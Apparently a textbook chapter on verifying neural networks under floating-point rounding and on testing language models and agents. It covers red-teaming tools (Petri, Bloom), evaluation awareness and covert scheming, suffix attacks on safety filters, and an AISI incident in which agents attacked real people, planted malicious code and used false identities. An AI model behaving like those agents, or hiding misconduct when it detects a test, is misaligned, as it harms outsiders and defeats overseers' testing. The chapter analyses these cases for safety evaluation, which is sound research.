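The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1. In single precision, the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 because it needs 25 binary digits, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision can store the extra digit and gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

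A verifier that bounds the exact answer could correctly compute 1 as both the lower and upper bound on this sum, but the deployed program would output 0.

A verifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic but unsound for the network as deployed. Szász and colleagues prove that this gap affects the methods verifiers use to guarantee soundness, including interval analysis and its variants. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of calculations in the environment where they run, and such networks could mislead every verifier they tested. They also argue that soundness for the deployed network requires much more computation.

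These networks were designed to deceive, so the result matters most to an engineer who receives a model from someone else. It doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, has evidence on both cases. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much an output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the top class leads by a margin m, the class cannot change within a distance ε as long as

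m > L × ε

In the two-neuron network, y changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At (0.8, 0), y is 1.6, which is 0.6 above the threshold for "high", so every input less than 0.3 from that point is also labeled "high".

Murray tested a certifier that applies this rule in exact arithmetic and comes with a formal proof of correctness. On three image classifiers, a search soon found pairs of inputs that violated its guarantees, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search found no violations with ordinary test images at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3. For these models, the rounding errors were tiny compared with the margins.

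He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, while the certifier's calculation hardly changed. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those guarantees. It also refuted 204 for the altered clothing classifier and 370 for the altered classifier of small photographs. The search can miss violations, so the true numbers may be higher.

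### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. For the 2026 contest, the organisers ran every submitted input on a fixed version of standard software and ignored the output that the tool had reported. Three cases on the two-neuron network illustrate the rule on tolerances:

| Property | Submitted input | y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is at most 1.999 | (1, 0) | 2 | Correct |
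| y is less than 2.00005 | (1, 0) | 2 | Correct within tolerance |
| y is at most 2 | (1.00005, 0) | 2.0001 | Incorrect |

The second input misses the required output by 0.00005, which is within the tolerance of 0.0001. The third lies outside the square, so no tolerance applies.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Without a tolerance, a tool could lose points for a real counterexample because the reference software rounds differently. But the reference run is only one way of computing the network's output, and a borderline input may be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. Fixing the software version makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't settle which machine's result is correct.

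### Verifying floating-point execution

One way to account for rounding is to add an allowance for it. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far rounding can shift the outputs at every input within distance ε. The margin then has to exceed L × ε plus this allowance. If rounding could reduce the margin by 0.01 in the two-neuron example, the guaranteed distance would fall from 0.3 to 0.295.

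This certifier rejected every guarantee that the earlier searches had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input, and its allowance for rounding only slightly reduced what it could certify, except on the model for small photographs. A comparable tool, ERAN, certified almost nothing on four of five image models in single precision because its allowance for rounding was too large.

Murray's method covers networks of fully connected layers with activation functions that involve no rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh. He used AI tools throughout the project, including for the proofs, but the Rocq theorem prover checked the theory. The program that issues the certificates is a separate Python implementation that has no machine-checked proof, so a bug there could still produce a false guarantee.

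PyRAT's developers also claim soundness for floating point, but in 2026 they limited the claim to runs on a CPU. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT as running on a machine without a GPU in 2025, but in 2026 it ran on a machine with one. The claim does not cover any 2026 proof that used the GPU.

A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a problem this can reveal. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A correct proof that the function never falls in exact arithmetic would therefore not hold for the code.

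Eight general-purpose software verifiers, tested on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, gave the right verdict on an average of 11 per cent and a wrong one on 3 per cent, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. The largest networks tested had 170,000 parameters, far fewer than many in the verification contest.

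### What a small region leaves out

Even a correct proof about the running code covers only the inputs in the stated region. Suppose a verifier proves that a photograph of a stop sign keeps its label when each pixel changes by up to 8 levels out of 255. If a cloud darkens every pixel by 10 levels, the new photograph lies outside the region, and the proof no longer applies. Proving the property for every photograph in a test set doesn't remove this limit, because the test set is a sample and gives only an estimate of how often the property holds for new photographs.

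Researchers have therefore tried to describe wider changes with a few numbers. One contest benchmark joins a generative model to a classifier of handwritten digits. The generative model turns a digit and a short list of latent values into a slanted version of the digit. The verifier then checks that the classifier labels this version correctly for every latent value in a region. One check can cover changes to many pixels at once, but only changes that the generative model can produce, so the proof doesn't cover real handwriting that slants in other ways.

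In another benchmark, the system to be verified combines a generator of road images with a discriminator that judges them. A proof about this system concerns the discriminator's judgement of an image, which may differ from a person's.

The camera benchmark for an indoor robot starts from a dense 3D scan of a room. Its designers calculate what the camera would see as it moves along or turns about one axis, and record the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier must prove that the label holds for every combination of pixel values within these limits. Most combinations are images that no camera position would produce, so the proof is harder than it needs to be, and a counterexample may be one of these impossible images. The proof also assumes that the scan is accurate and that nothing else in the room changes.

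A benchmark on sentences has a similar problem. Its designers rewrite a sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, use a language model to convert each version into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier then checks a small classifier over the whole box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and other paraphrases may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

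For control tasks, a proof can cover every state in a bounded range. One benchmark uses a safety certificate, here meaning a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things:

- Every state marked as safe respects the safety limits.
- From every marked state, the controller's next action leads to another marked state.

According to the proof, a system that starts in a marked state stays within the limits at every later step, so nobody has to list typical situations in advance. But the proof relies on equations for how the system moves, and these may be wrong.

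Suppose a certificate marks a car as safe whenever it can stop before a wall, and the equations assume that the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. At 12 metres per second the car needs 12 metres to stop, so the certificate marks it as safe 20 metres from the wall. On ice, where the brakes slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 36 metres and hits the wall.

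## Generating tests for language models and agents

Language models read text and write it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Earlier methods relied on distances between inputs, but sentences have no natural distance like the 0.1 between the points (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0) in the two-neuron network's square. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. Tokens also come from a fixed list, so a search can't move a word by 0.01 in the direction of a gradient. A tester who wants to check something like local robustness has to list the permitted rewrites instead of choosing a distance ε.

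The quality of a reply is a matter of degree. A summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a piece of advice is harmful. Testers therefore need a grader, a person or another model, to score each reply.

Most deployed language models also choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next. If a prompt has a 10 per cent chance of producing a bad reply on each run, five runs have a 59 per cent chance of all passing.

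An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work on a task over many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that makes a serious error on one step in 1,000 has a 39 per cent chance of making at least one in a 500-step task. Errors often aren't independent, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

### Models that write test questions

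Ethan Perez and colleagues automated the writing of test prompts in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters in four steps:

1. A second language model writes questions.
2. The chatbot answers them.
3. A classifier scores each answer for offensive language.
4. The researchers use the questions that led to offensive answers to guide the next round of writing.

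In the first round, the second model wrote 500,000 questions, and the classifier marked about 18,000 of the answers, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. The researchers then tried several ways to refine the search. The most aggressive, reinforcement learning with a reward for each offensive answer, raised the share above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Some search methods reward variety because thousands of failures can come from one weakness.

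Neither percentage shows how often real users would receive an offensive answer, because users ask different questions. Both also depend on the classifier, which acted as the oracle.

### Petri

A single question can't show how a model behaves as an agent, because an agent needs files, tools and people to interact with. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that simulates all of these. Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models. The researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction, and the tool does most of the rest:

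1. An auditor, which is itself a language model, reads the instruction, writes the opening messages and invents tools for the model under test, called the target.
2. The target replies or uses a tool.
3. The auditor writes the user's next message or the tool's invented result. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different.
4. A judge model picks out important passages from the finished transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.
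5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and improves the instructions.

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. The transcripts included cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with harmful requests.

Many of the instructions are not designed to provoke a given behaviour, so the average scores depend on the mix of instructions and are not failure rates. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores only to compare models.

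A follow-up experiment raised doubts about what such scenarios measure. The researchers placed models in fictional companies and left evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company even when the files instead described something harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were responding partly to how the story was set up. If so, dramatic tests may be a poor guide to how models behave in an ordinary office.

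Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now work on Petri together. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seed instructions.

### Bloom

Petri helps researchers discover what kinds of bad behaviour a model shows. To measure how often one particular kind occurs, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, use a tool with four stages:

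- Understanding: a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example.
- Ideation: a model writes many scenarios that might provoke the behaviour.
- Rollout: a model plays the user and the tools in each scenario while the target responds.
- Judgment: a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

The main result is the elicitation rate:

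elicitation rate = (transcripts that score at least 7) / (all transcripts)

Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. One behaviour was a tendency to favour options linked to the model itself.

Bloom's developers checked the tool on models with known faults, much as *SoundnessBench* checks verifiers with planted counterexamples. They gave ten copies of Claude models hidden instructions, each describing a different odd behaviour, and compared them with unaltered copies. Bloom distinguished the altered copies from the unaltered ones in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, the odd behaviour was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often.

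The result can depend heavily on which model conducts the conversations. For one of the odd behaviours, the altered and unaltered copies differed by about 6 points when most models conducted the conversations, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. A low elicitation rate may therefore mean that the tester was weak, just as a weak gradient search once made defensive distillation look secure.

Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave similar results each time, while those in the middle varied a lot. A single run of a scenario in the middle group is therefore weak evidence of how the target usually behaves.

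### Grader error

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with scores from 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, where 1 means both put the transcripts in the same order. The next best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved the models' results.

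A judge can give the same transcript different scores on different runs. In preliminary tests of Petri, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Some judges also appeared to be biased. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models better scores than other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to those of the other judges.

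Even a small error rate in the judge matters when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts show the behaviour, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 real cases and about 20 false ones, so the measured rate will be about 2.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

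true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1 per cent. If the tester thought the false alarm rate was 2.5 per cent, the result would be 0.4 per cent. People would have to label thousands of harmless transcripts to tell a rate of 2 per cent from 2.5, far more than the 40 in the Bloom study.

### Neuron coverage in language models

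Most studies of neuron coverage have used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made altered copies, some that changed the model's answer and some that didn't. Adding copies that changed the answer raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than adding the same number of copies that didn't. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not they revealed errors.

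Coverage was a better measure of variety. On classification tasks, it correctly ranked test sets by the variety of their texts in 26 of 33 comparisons, and by how evenly they covered the classes in 30 of 33.

The researchers also compared coverage-guided fuzzing with unguided fuzzing, the baseline that Vekariya and colleagues left out. Each method generated 10,000 texts by changing words or tenses or by repeating words:

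| Guidance | Texts that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage, both sides | 1,815 |
| Boundary coverage, upper side only | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone made no clear difference, since chance could easily explain 15 extra failures. All three criteria together found 29 per cent more failures than unguided fuzzing. But the guided search could alter the same text repeatedly, while the unguided one seems to have altered only the original texts. Some of the gain may come from these larger accumulated changes, which are also more likely to change a text's correct label. The search using all three criteria took about 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues give no time for the unguided search, so the table doesn't show which method finds more failures per minute.

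### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Some outputs are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simple case that needs no grader. They asked how often a model ranks one particular token as the most likely next one when its inputs are drawn at random from a known distribution.

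They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens that were the model's top prediction on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true frequencies, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs, so counting how often a token was the top prediction would usually give an estimate of zero.

One group of methods uses importance sampling. The other group does not need to find an input that produces the token. Its main method records the values in the model's last layer on each run and splits them into two parts. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

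This works only if the two parts vary independently. The method chooses them to make this roughly true, but the estimate can be wrong when they depend on each other. In the two-neuron network, the input (1, 0.5) gives h1 = 1.5 and (1, −0.5) gives h2 = 1.5. Combining these values gives y = 3, although y never exceeds 2. A tester would then wrongly estimate that the property "y is at most 2.5" sometimes fails.

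Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both groups of methods did better than counting. But if a model misbehaved only after a secret password, a search would be unlikely to find the password, so methods that don't need an example of the misbehavior are still of interest.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

Jones and colleagues, who pointed out how small evaluation sets are compared with deployment, propose a way to extrapolate from one to the other. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific reply, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which gives p even when it is far too small to measure by sampling. They then convert p into a score:

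ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 1,000. The line through these two points gives the forecasts in the last three rows:

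| Number of queries | Typical highest p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 42% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, even the query most likely to produce the behaviour would do so only once in 1,000 replies, so the tester would probably not see it. Among a million queries, one would probably produce it almost half the time.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. In one set of experiments, 86 per cent of their forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but too rough to show that a model meets a strict limit. Small errors in the test also affect the forecast. If p in the first row were 0.001 per cent instead, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 42 to 22 per cent.

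The forecast assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. It doesn't cover attackers who keep rewriting a query until it works, or a new group of users with different requests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that someone is testing it. All the estimates above assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in the same situation in real use, and they can be badly wrong if it doesn't.

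Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the measured rate will be 2 per cent. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10 per cent.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts of both kinds and asked how likely each transcript was to come from a test. When one test transcript was paired with one real transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, gave the test transcript the higher probability in 83 per cent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92. Models have improved a great deal since then.

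A model can also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Bronson Schoen and colleagues studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by altering models' written reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, when the reasoning mentioned a test, and more when the researchers removed such mentions.

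Automatically written tests contain many clues that they are tests. Some of Petri's early scenarios used dates from before the end of the target's training data, so the target could infer that the conversation wasn't live. The auditor's messages also contained 5.8 times as many questions as real users' messages and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to remove such clues in two ways. A second model checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten, and the researchers rewrote the seed instructions by hand. Together, the two reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. The rewritten instructions alone reduced it by 21.7 per cent, and the automatic check alone by 37.2 per cent.

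These figures include only cases where the model wrote that it was being tested. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the changes affect such cases.

Greater realism also made some tests less effective. To avoid obvious traps, the researchers moved the opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic, unrequested actions, apparently because they missed the opportunities. A tester could easily mistake the drop for better behaviour.

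Another approach is to simulate the setting where the model will be used. AISI built a tool on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent inside an AI company. Other researchers have let the target model choose the most realistic of several drafts of each auditor message. With this method, concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5, so more realistic tests don't always make a model look worse. The target models could still usually tell the simulated conversation from a real one.

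According to Anthropic, how much a worrying transcript matters for real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

### AISI's 122 agent runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a routine test of how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of these runs, in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

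The counts by model follow from the report, and the last column gives exact 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall figure of 8 per cent depends on how many runs each model had. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the figure would probably have been closer to 21 per cent. The third row also covers 44 runs spread over five models, which is too few to learn much about any one of them.

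The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the runs were independent, and these runs affected one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

The results also apply only to unusual conditions:

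- The agents had open access to the internet.
- AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.
- Nobody had told the agents not to target real people.

Some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

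It is also unclear whether the agents knew that their actions had real effects. Testers usually worry that evaluation awareness makes a model behave better in a test than in use. Here, an agent that mistook real people for part of an exercise might instead do things to them that it would otherwise avoid.

An agent with internet access can do real damage during a test, whereas a classifier that mislabels a test image harms nobody. AISI noticed unusual traffic through its general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It is now tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

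### What has been proved about transformers

Researchers have proved some properties of small transformers that process text. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Zhouxing Shi and colleagues studied transformers of up to three layers that label a review as positive or negative. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers proved that the label stays the same when the numbers for one or two words change slightly, though most of these changes don't correspond to any real word.

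*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), by Gregory Bonaert and colleagues, presents a verifier that can prove a transformer's label for a sentence stays the same when any of the words are replaced by synonyms from a fixed list. If each of ten words has four synonyms, one proof covers nearly 10 million sentences. The proof doesn't cover synonyms missing from the list or changes in word order.

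These networks only classify text, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, studies a transformer that predicts a token. The transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The researchers found shorter proofs based on how the network works internally, but these generally guaranteed a lower accuracy.

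A proof about a larger system is possible if it doesn't depend on the inside of the network. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar and colleagues considered attackers who add text to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. Their method runs the filter on the whole prompt and on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a set limit, such as 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter rejects any version. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the method rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have rejected that request alone.

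This argument holds for a filter of any size, but it doesn't show that the filter recognises harmful requests. It also doesn't cover attackers who reword the request instead of adding to it. Because the filter runs 21 checks on each prompt instead of one, it has more chances to reject a harmless prompt.

No one has come close to proving a comparable property of a deployed language model by analysing its network. The network that Gross and colleagues studied has fewer than 10,000 parameters, and the vision transformers in the 2026 verification contest have fewer than 80,000, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. Language models also have far more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

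A faster verifier would still need a property to prove, and nobody has an exact formula for "this reply is harmless". An engineer could instead try to prove that a grader model's harm score always stays below a limit, but the proof would not rule out harmful replies that the grader mistakenly scores below that limit.
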